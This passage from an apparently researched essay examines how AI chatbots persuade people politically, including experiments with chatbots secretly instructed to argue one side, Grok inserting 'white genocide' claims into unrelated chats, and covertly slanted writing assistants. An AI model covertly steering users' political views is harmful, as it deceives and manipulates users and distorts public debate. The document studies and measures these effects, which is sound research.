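About 31 percent of the participants in the policy conversations did not answer the ten-month follow-up, and 16 percent of Lin and colleagues' American participants did not return. Dropout can distort estimates of how much of the effect survives if the people who leave differ from those who return in how their opinions developed. For example, if half the participants kept 6 points of the effect and half kept nothing, the true average would be 3. If 90 percent of the first half returned but only 60 percent of the second, the average among those who returned would be 3.6. The opposite pattern would make the effect seem to fade faster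 than it did.

A harsh test is to assume that everyone who dropped out went straight back to their original opinion. When Lin and colleagues did this, their coefficient fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The same assumption, applied roughly to the ten-month result, would reduce the effect from 1.9 points to about 1.3, or a tenth of the immediate effect.

The real distortion from dropout is probably smaller. Among those who returned after ten months, the models' immediate effect had been 12.9 points, close to the average for all participants, so the returners had not been unusually easy or hard to persuade. They had also held about four conversations on average, each with a randomly chosen partner, so someone who dropped out often removed several kinds of conversation from the data at once. People who had talked with models were as likely to return as those who had talked with humans, and the models'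 lead remained when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues adjusted for dropout.

### Pleasing the researcher

Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Somebody who has just heard 14 minutes of arguments for a policy can easily guess what that answer is. To give it ten months later, they would have to remember which side their partner took and still want to please the researcher. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by politeness or careless answering.

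This argument supports the 1.9 points that survived, but it has little bearing on the 11 that did not. Those could have been sincere opinions that wore off, politeness that ended with the session, or both. Psychologists have long worried about this problem. In 1978, Thomas Cook and Brian Flay suggested that much of the attitude change in earlier experiments might have been only "elastic shifts" produced by the situation.

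The donation experiment gives one reason to think that short-lived changes can be sincere, since participants gave up money they could have kept, although the sums were small. Hill and colleagues found another by comparing official results of the 2000 presidential election across counties that had received different amounts of advertising. Each time a household saw an advertisement on the day before the election, the effect on the vote was about 28 times as large as when it saw one in the previous six weeks. These voters acted on opinions that might not have lasted another week.

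A campaign that relies on changes of opinion that fade has to keep paying to renew them until the vote. Meg Whitman spent $140 million on the 2010 race for governor of California, mostly on summer advertising, while Jerry Brown spent $25 million. Whitman led until mid-September, fell behind once Brown began to spend, and lost clearly. Waiting until the last weeks doesn't easily solve this, because ordinary campaign contact persuades the fewest people then.

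## How often persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

Nearly everyone in the chatbot experiments had agreed, for pay, to discuss a political topic the researchers chose. Outside a study, people open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a trip. Anyone who wants to persuade them has to wait for them to bring up politics, insert it into a conversation about something else, or pay to start a new conversation.

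### How often people bring up politics

The best public counts come from *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It covers 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes following the news and dealing with government services. 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. In about 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000, the user asked for advice on whom or what to vote for.

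Free Systems' separate analysis, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, found that politics made up about half a percent of American use, ranking next to home furnishing among 189 topics. Only 3 percent of the political conversations, or about 0.015 percent of all American conversations, ended in advice or a recommendation. This is close to Anthropic's figure for voting advice, although the two categories aren't identical. ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, and they may behave differently.

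The political share of conversations rises as a vote approaches. In states that held primaries in May, it rose by about 20 percent, according to Free Systems. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on the day of the midterms, about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting. The election share was about ten times what it had been in late September. In 2024, Anthropic found that this share was just over 1 percent in the weeks before the presidential election. The effect of an argument also has the least time to fade before people vote if they encounter it on Election Day.

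These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ever discuss an election is larger. Somebody who has 65 conversations in two months, each with a 0.51 percent chance of being about an election, has a 28 percent chance of discussing one at least once. The true share of people is probably lower than 28 percent, because a few people interested in politics account for many of the political conversations.

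Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which candidates best matched his values. If voters are easiest to persuade where they know little, as the information account of campaign effects implies, they are consulting chatbots most in the contests where a biased answer could influence them most. The largest effects in Lin and colleagues' election experiments also came from a ballot measure.

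But most of these answers are not attempts at persuasion. A chatbot that compares candidates fairly may help someone decide without pushing them to either side. It starts to persuade if its developer instructs it to favour one side, or if someone else shapes the material it draws on. Campaigns are already trying to shape that material. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, strategists are publishing more online in formats that chatbots seem more likely to draw on, such as bullet points.

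### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A company that controls a chatbot can have it bring up politics without being asked. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once. A more careful company might have its chatbot argue only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot to test how well that would work.

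Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About one in 1,100 enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters at large. The study's chatbot could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations, much like a commercial product. Participants could give it a summary of their preferences written by the chatbot they normally used. For four weeks they used it for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

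On 4 August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the same chatbot without the instruction. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

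At the end, all three groups answered three questions about basic income. The group of 632 then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the others chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again. This let the researchers compare covert and open persuasion on the same issue and scale, among people recruited in the same way.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then put an economic news story on every participant's home screen and suggested economic topics for conversation. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had encountered at least one mention of basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching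 60 percent would have taken another 11 weeks.

People in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, about 65 each. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of them, or just over two per person, and clearly argued its assigned side in only about 1.2 per person. When assigned to oppose basic income, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

The table gives the effects, with 95 percent confidence intervals. In the second column, support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in favour.

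| Persuasion | Effect on opinion (SD) | Effect on a hypothetical vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect equals about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. Under the more usual two-sided test it is borderline, because the confidence interval just touches zero. In seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, a single question on basic income showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

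### Why the covert arguments did so little

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments. This is only partly because the covert arguments rarely reached people. Even with a correction for the people they never reached, their effect (the complier effect) was only 0.068 SD.

Part of the remaining gap is probably due to fading. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but many people in the covert group had last read about basic income weeks before the survey. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours before they completed the survey. Among them the complier effect was 0.14 SD, twice as large as in the whole sample. A rough account of the tenfold gap is then

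2 (people not reached) × 2 (time since the argument) × 2.5 (weaker argument) = 10

The last two factors are uncertain. The 24-hour estimate comes from only 623 people, selected by what they happened to talk about, and its margin of error spans about 0.04 to 0.24 SD. Extending the window to a week gives a complier effect of 0.087 SD, close to the figure for the full sample.

Even when the argument is new, a passing mention seems to be weaker than a conversation devoted to the subject. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants in the covert conversations were also thinking about something else. A model's effect closely follows the number of claims it makes, so a couple of sentences in an answer about household budgets could hardly have matched a full argument.

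A hidden aim can work when something guarantees that people will discuss the subject at length, so secrecy was not what held back the covert arguments about basic income. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for some of them secretly instructed it to defend social media's effect on mental health. Compared with a balanced version, this moved opinion by 0.17 SD (0.10 to 0.24), five times the effect of the basic income arguments. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine.

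It is less clear whether more mentions would have helped. Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions did not move detectably further. This is weak evidence that the amount of persuasion doesn't matter. If each conversation had shifted opinions by the same small amount, the expected difference between the two groups would have been only about 0.03 SD, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

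Researchers knew about this kind of gap long before chatbots. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to reconcile experiments, which often changed many people's attitudes, with surveys of real audiences, which found that mass communication changed few. He pointed out that experimenters had captive audiences, measured attitudes soon after the message and tended to choose issues on which people were not deeply committed. The comparisons by Barabas and Jerit and by Jerit and colleagues later found the same gap with news coverage.

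The basic income experiment tests Hovland's explanation more sharply because the issue was the same in both conditions, so the choice of an easier issue can't explain the tenfold difference. The captive audience, the short delay, and the difference between a full argument and a passing remark can together explain much of it. An open conversation about basic income that people had sought out might well have had a large effect, but the experiment did not include one.

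### Users' suspicions

Even this restrained chatbot made some people suspicious. People in the covert group agreed more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). These differences are small, about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, but Velez and colleagues argue that a company could lose customers because of them.

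People rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than the control group rated the chat about autumn. It was far more conspicuous than the covert chatbot, but it also changed far more opinions. The ratio of suspicion to persuasion was about 4.3 for the open conversation and 3.8 for the covert chatbot. By this crude measure, secrecy gained the persuader almost nothing, because the covert chatbot aroused less suspicion mainly by persuading less. But the covert chatbot's effect is so uncertain that its true ratio could be quite different.

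Suspicion did not noticeably change people's behavior. The covert group reported as much trust in the platform as the others and sent about as many messages (4 fewer per person, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more). These results may not carry over to commercial products, because the participants were paid to keep using the platform, while dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor.

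### Reasons the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere

Velez and colleagues list limitations that could bias their results in either direction. Several features of the experiment should have made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. Basic income is unfamiliar to many people and has attracted politicians in both parties, so opinions on it should move more than opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate. It is also easier to bring up in conversation. Economic problems featured in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. About 0.7 percent concerned the approaching midterms. Participants were also paid for their conversations and nudged towards economic subjects.

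However, a determined company could do more than add a paragraph to its chatbot's instructions. It could train the model to persuade, or steer its web searches towards favourable sources. Its users might have used the chatbot for years instead of a month, and they would not have signed a consent form saying they might see persuasive information. Most participants also used only the platform's default model, DeepSeek V3.2, which was less persuasive than the other available model, Claude Sonnet 5.

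The chatbot's restraint may be the most important limitation, because a company could quickly remove it. By the researchers' classification, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 11 percent of the conversations that offered an opening. Since it mentioned the subject in 3.4 percent of all conversations, up to three in ten may have contained an opening. A pushier chatbot could have raised the subject with many more people and much more often.

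An openly persuasive chatbot would also have been less pleasant to use and easier to detect. When a model answered the same opening messages under the openly persuasive instruction, a program trained to predict which replies people prefer rated its replies 0.41 SD lower on average than the covert ones. Auditors outside the company could also find the bias by sending the chatbot the same questions at intervals and comparing its answers. Promoting a general left-wing or right-wing view would create more opportunities to persuade than promoting a single policy, but it would also alter more answers that an auditor could find.

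The experiment can't show how long the covert effect lasts. The researchers had planned a second survey for four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

### The price of a conversation

An AI company already has its users' attention. A campaign does not, and has to pay for it. Chen and colleagues therefore judge chatbots by what it costs to get somebody into a conversation as well as by what the conversation does to their opinion:

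cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share of those people persuaded

The researchers took the share persuaded from their experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants. About 5 of the original 13 percentage points of extra support remained a month later, for both the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher, and they used that later figure. To find the cost of a conversation, they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, first without payment and then with a one-dollar reward, and calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. For comparison, they calculated the cost of showing voters a video as a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip.

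| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The journal version gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

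Chatbots come out cheaper in this table largely because Chen and colleagues assumed different discounts for chatbots and video. They applied the full survey effect for the chatbot but only 1 percent of it for the video, the lowest of their experts' guesses. At the median guess of 14 percent, the video would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. To match this at $2.39 a conversation, a chatbot would need a lasting effect of about 33 points, far larger than any effect in the experiments.

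The researchers state both assumptions, and they had a reason to discount the video more heavily. Someone who types replies to a chatbot has read at least some of what it wrote, whereas a viewer may look away from an advertisement. But applying no discount to the chatbot is hard to defend, because the people who answered the Meta advertisement engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did. Of the 102 who wrote to it in return for the reward, 29 sent a single message and left. Counting only the other 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73, even if the conversation was as effective for them as in the survey.

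In the later benchmark by some of the same researchers, the 2025 models raised support for the tuition policy by about 20 points, compared with 13 for the older models. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost through Prolific would fall from $48 to about $31, still more than $7.

Chatbots are also limited by how many people are willing to talk to them. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. Advertising to 130 million American adults on Meta would produce roughly 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 supporters, or nearly 300,000 at the experts' median guess.

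Chen and colleagues sometimes call these supporters "votes", but the 5-point change was in opinion on one policy. A conversation had a much smaller effect on the choice between two presidential candidates, so the same budget would win far fewer votes in a presidential race. The earlier estimate for television in such a race was about $200 per net vote.

### Campaigns that send the first text

Text messages let a campaign start a conversation with voters without buying an advertisement. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterms. The campaign supplies approved material and instructions, and the chatbot can hold thousands of conversations in a day. It records what voters care about and in some cases tries to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, is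 "personally pretty against AI" but used a chatbot because he wanted voters to feel heard.

Several companies sell such systems, including Convos. Its co-founder, Andrew Missey, told the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that conversations should work better than a block of text with a link (*A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*). In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some predict that AI will revolutionize campaigns, while others in the texting business call political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

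There is little evidence on the effect of these conversations. CBS News reports that early research suggests the approach can work, but a survey experiment is weak evidence about the effect of unsolicited texts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a case study that Convos published about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, but Convos sells the product, and its own account is a poor substitute for a randomized trial. Campaigns could easily run such trials by not texting a random part of the phone lists they already have.

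The result of texting voters would depend mostly on how many reply. If they responded as rarely as people who saw the paid advertisement on Meta, about 9 in 1,000 would write two or more messages. If each of those conversations also won votes at roughly the rate found in the American election experiment, about 2 in 100, then 1,000 texts would win about 0.2 votes. Ordinary campaign contact, at Kalla and Broockman's average of 0.13 percentage points, wins 1.3 votes per 1,000 people. To match that, about 65 of every 1,000 people texted would have to hold a conversation. Texting costs little, so a campaign might still find it worthwhile at a lower rate, and it may do more to remind supporters to vote than to convert opponents.

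In an experiment in the United States and Britain, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*) found that people judged a campaign's outreach more harshly when it aimed to persuade, and also when it used AI. A campaign could therefore win over a few of the people who reply while annoying many who don't. A study that measured only people who took part in a conversation would miss that annoyance.

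### Accusations of bias and warnings

In ordinary life, people also hear what others say about chatbots, and politicians increasingly accuse language models of favouring the other side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such accusations. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party, which reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28 percent compared with a neutral message.

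A more general warning may work at least as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models usually argued against the participant's initial view.

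Orchinik and Rand estimate from the two experiments combined that the warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (37 to 60). Telling people exactly which position the model would argue for worked no better than the general warning. The warnings did not detectably reduce trust in AI as a whole (a change of −0.8 points out of 100, −2.4 to 0.7).

The 48 percent figure depends on how the results are averaged. Opinions moved by very different amounts on different topics, so the researchers converted each reduction into a percentage before pooling. When they pooled the reductions in points instead, the warnings cut the change by 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4). People without a warning had moved by 8.4 points on average, so this is closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently and neither is wrong, but "roughly half" is probably at the optimistic end. Some people who saw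 a warning may also have changed their minds more than they reported, because they could tell from the warning how a careful person would answer.

These results are stronger than those for labels. Telling people that a machine wrote a message hardly affected how much the message persuaded them, and in the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI. People seem to resist when they suspect a motive. A similar warning had no clear effect in the conspiracy experiments, but those dealt with factual beliefs.

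A provider that wanted to influence its users would have no reason to show them such a warning, but its political opponents would, and journalists and regulators might. Warnings would not necessarily help people tell good arguments from bad ones. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions, so the people who had read that it was biased kept more of them.

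## What the effects could add up to across a population

A leaflet reaches a voter once, and its effect then fades. People use chatbots all year, so while the effect of one conversation is fading they may be having another. The change in a whole public's opinion therefore depends on how often persuasive conversations happen and how long each one keeps working:

shift after T months = conversations per person per month × immediate effect × surviving share summed over T months

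Take the 12.9 points that newer models achieved in Britain, and the illustrative decay curve in which 14 percent of the effect never fades. If conversations are spread evenly over a year, the surviving shares add up to

0.14 × 12 + 0.86 ÷ 1.24 = 1.68 + 0.69 = 2.37

If one person in a hundred has a persuasive conversation each month, average opinion will have moved by 0.3 points after a year (0.01 × 12.9 × 2.37). If one in ten does, it will have moved by 3 points, or about 4 percentage points of support in the earlier example of a public whose opinions follow a bell curve.

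The model would have to argue for the same side of the same issue in all of those conversations. If they were divided evenly among ten issues, the 3 points would shrink to 0.3 on each. The conversations would also have to be full arguments, like the 14-minute exchanges in the British experiments. In the eight-week covert experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued its side in about 1.2 conversations per person. If each of those had moved people as much as a full conversation about basic income, the shift would have been about 7 points out of 100, but the measured shift was 1.2.

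Participants in that experiment had about 35 conversations a month because the researchers paid them to keep chatting. If their habits matched those of American Claude users in late September 2026, they would have 0.18 conversations a month about elections or voting, and 0.0035 a month asking for advice on how to vote. A chatbot that answered every request for voting advice with a full case for one side would move average opinion by about 0.1 points in a year, even if each of those conversations moved opinion by 12.9 points. To reach 0.1 such conversations a month, the chatbot would have to make a full case for one side in more than half of all conversations about elections or voting.

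### One year and ten years

The ten-year forecast depends almost entirely on the exact shape of the decay, which matters little for the one-year forecast. The table uses an assumed rate of 0.1 and an assumed immediate effect of 12.9 points.

| What happens to the effect of each conversation | Shift after 1 year (points) | Shift after 10 years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 61% of what is left fades every month | 1.4 | 1.4 |
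| 14% outlasts the rest but halves every two years | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Fading slows down but never stops | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| 14% is permanent | 3.1 | 22.6 |

In the first row, new conversations soon only replace the effect that has faded, so the average stops moving. If part of the effect is permanent, each conversation permanently adds about 1.8 points, and the total grows as long as the conversations continue. The ten-month follow-up is evidence against the first row, because some of the effect remained. It can't distinguish between the other three rows, because nobody has followed participants for two years.

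### Repetition, opponents and the audience

The sum also gives a twelfth conversation the same effect as the first. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research. Later conversations will probably add less, since the strongest arguments come early and people have less room left to move. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody can be moved permanently by more than 30 points, and that each conversation closes 6 percent of the remaining distance. The first would produce a lasting change of 1.8 points, but twelve would produce 15.7 points instead of 21.6. Repetition could also increase the lasting effect by reminding people of an argument before they forget it. In the covert experiment, the effect was larger among the heaviest users of the platform, although most differences between subgroups there were too imprecise to rely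 on.

Opposing persuaders cut the total much faster. If 60 of every 100 conversations argue for a policy and 40 argue against it with equal skill, 80 of them cancel out and the average shift falls from 3 points to 0.6. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford adds in *Language models are persuasive* that whatever originally led people to a belief is likely to reassert itself after they close the chat. That is a good reason to expect fading, but the decay curve already includes it, because participants spent the months before the follow-up among their usual friends and news sources. The curve does not include the effect of an opponent with an equally good chatbot.

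The average can also hide a lot of movement when opposing shifts cancel out. If half the public moved 5 points to the left and the other half moved 5 points to the right, the average would stay the same, but the two halves would end up 10 points further apart. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an extreme version of this division, in which people who fear manipulation by somebody else's AI limit themselves and their children to content that matches their own ideology, until society splits into isolated groups.

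The total effect also depends on who has the conversations. Multiplying the average rate of conversations by the average effect gives the right answer only if the two are unrelated, and Velez and colleagues expect the people who bring up politics to be the most engaged, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. Suppose a tenth of the public has one political conversation a month and moves 4 points each time, while everyone else would move 15 points but never has one. The average rate is 0.1 conversations a month and the average effect is 13.9 points, so multiplying them gives 1.39 points a month before any fading, whereas the true figure is 0.4.

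Reach matters more than persuasive skill to the total effect across a population. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite Ben Tappin's argument that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. Using ten times the computing power adds about 1.6 points to a chatbot's effect, an increase of roughly an eighth, whereas holding ten times as many conversations multiplies the total effect by ten, at least until repetition and opposition reduce the gains.

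### Years of partisan television

No chatbot has argued for one side long enough for anyone to measure the total effect on a population, but a television channel has. Fox News started in 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times, so some American towns had a conservative news channel years before similar towns did. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in more than 9,000 towns. Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where cable carried the channel. Only a minority of people watched it, so the channel must have persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers, depending on how one counts the audience.

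*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used Fox News's position in the cable line-up to estimate its effect on voting. People watch a channel a little more when it has a low number, and the numbers differ between places for reasons that seem unrelated to politics. Where the position led people to watch 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 points higher. The paper's model of how viewers' politics develop implies that without Fox, the Republican share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 figure rests on more assumptions than the 0.3-point estimate, because no one could observe that election without Fox.

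These results suggest that the estimate overstates the effect of chatbots. One conversation moved Americans' preference between Harris and Trump by about 1.4 points. At a rate of 0.1, that comes to 0.3 points after a year, from about ten minutes of conversation per person. Viewers needed more than two hours of extra Fox a year for a similar change in the vote. A chatbot may well be more effective per minute, since it answers the voter's own concerns while a television is often on with nobody watching, but a twelvefold advantage would be surprising.

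In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox viewers and paid a randomly chosen group of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week. After a month, the switchers knew more about what CNN had been covering, such as the course of the pandemic, and held different views on several current issues. They rated Donald Trump somewhat lower, and more of them thought Fox would not report it if he did something wrong. When the payments ended, they mostly went back to Fox, and two months later the effects had largely disappeared.

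So even strong partisans can change their views when their main source of news changes. Their old opinions returned when they went back to their old channel, which makes it less likely that some of the effect is permanent. Fox may maintain its viewers' opinions by reaching them every evening. If so, its effect would level off while they kept watching and shrink if they stopped, and the effect of a slanted chatbot would be closer to the upper rows of the table than to the last one.

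### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media companies control what appears in people's feeds, as a chatbot's owner controls what it says, and researchers have run randomized experiments on those feeds. Before the 2020 American election, a team working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in order of time instead of one ranked by an algorithm (Guess and colleagues, 2023). For other Facebook users, the team cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023). Both changes lasted three months, and neither detectably changed users' political attitudes. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes another experiment, which removed political advertisements from people's feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign and had no detectable effect on their knowledge, their turnout or their opinion of the candidates.

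Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show people more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party. After ten days, this had changed how warmly they felt towards that party by about 2 points out of 100. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several current issues, including the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine, but their party identification didn't change. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't become less conservative on those issues.

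Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This makes the Meta results less reassuring, because removing an influence may change nothing if its earlier effects persist. Likewise, a trial that gave long-standing users of a slanted chatbot a neutral one for two months might find no change, even if the slant had shifted their views earlier.

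### Why campaigns can fail where a channel succeeds

The television results are compatible with the campaign experiments because the two measure different things. Campaign experiments measure the effect of one more contact, whereas the Fox studies compare places where people had a whole channel for years with places where they did not. One more contact can have almost no effect even when people's total exposure has a substantial one.

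A news channel also has advantages over a campaign. Its viewers choose it and come back to it. It decides which events they hear about, whereas a canvasser has to argue with voters who already know the main facts. Campaigns face opponents trying to reach the same voters with the opposite message, but many Fox viewers see little of the other side's coverage.

The two estimates are also closer than they look, because the Fox News effect of 0.4 to 0.7 points across a whole town overlaps with Kalla and Broockman's interval for campaign contact, which reaches 0.55. Researchers could detect the Fox News effect because they had official returns from thousands of towns.

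A chatbot that a campaign uses to text voters is one more campaign contact, but a general assistant that people consult every day, and that answers every question with the same slight lean, is more like the channel.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

A model may favour one view because of its training data, even if nobody intended it to, and people who use it to draft emails and posts will encounter that view without having asked for an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) call this "latent persuasion" in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* and were among the first to test it.

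"Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views" describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for some participants and criticise it for others. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

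The participants' own opinions also moved, but less. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The effects were 0.22 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one, close to the 0.17 SD that Velez and colleagues found for a chatbot that secretly defended social media. The researchers had chosen the topic here too.

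Laziness explains only part of the change in what people wrote. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant's suggestions, and the assistant still influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10 percent of those whose view it supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose view it contradicted.

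Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information was the main cause, since the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence rather than shifting gradually as arguments accumulated. They suggest that people partly infer their opinions from what they have written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another possible mechanism. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they chose from. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect.

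Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on several political issues with 2,582 people. Their abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that attitudes converged towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12 points out of 100, on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes shifted even when people rejected the suggested text. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and warnings about the bias, before or after the task, did not prevent the shift. Warnings did reduce the effect of persuasive conversations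 in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, perhaps because people can resist somebody else's argument more easily than a sentence they have just written.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) extends this from opinions to decisions. Republicans and Democrats discussed little-known topics and divided a public budget with the help of a model that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral, and its slant influenced their decisions.

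If 30 percent of adults use such an assistant and a tenth of them write about a particular issue in any month, the rate in the formula is 0.03. If each occasion moves them by 0.2 SD, or 6 points when opinions have a standard deviation of 30, the population average moves by roughly 0.03 × 6 × 2.37 = 0.4 points after a year. The decay curve comes from conversations, because the writing experiments measured opinions only shortly after the task. The estimate also assumes a heavy slant, since Jakesch and colleagues built their assistant to be extreme, and 86 percent of its full-sentence suggestions argued the assigned side. A commercial product with only a slight slant would have a smaller effect.

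A campaign's opponents reply to its arguments, but few people would think to rebut an autocomplete's suggestions, so nothing automatically counters a single slanted product. If the products on the market lean in different directions, their effects would partly offset one another, but products trained on similar data might all lean the same way.

A slant can also change public debate without changing anyone's mind. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions and received a paragraph written by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT to express them. They could edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they made edits only 23 percent of the time, most of them minor. Readers of such paragraphs would partly be learning the model's version of people's opinions.

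### Culture and the wish to put things right

Elections are supposed to correct mistakes. If a government does badly, voters notice, want something else and replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this correction without a sudden takeover, partly through its influence on culture.

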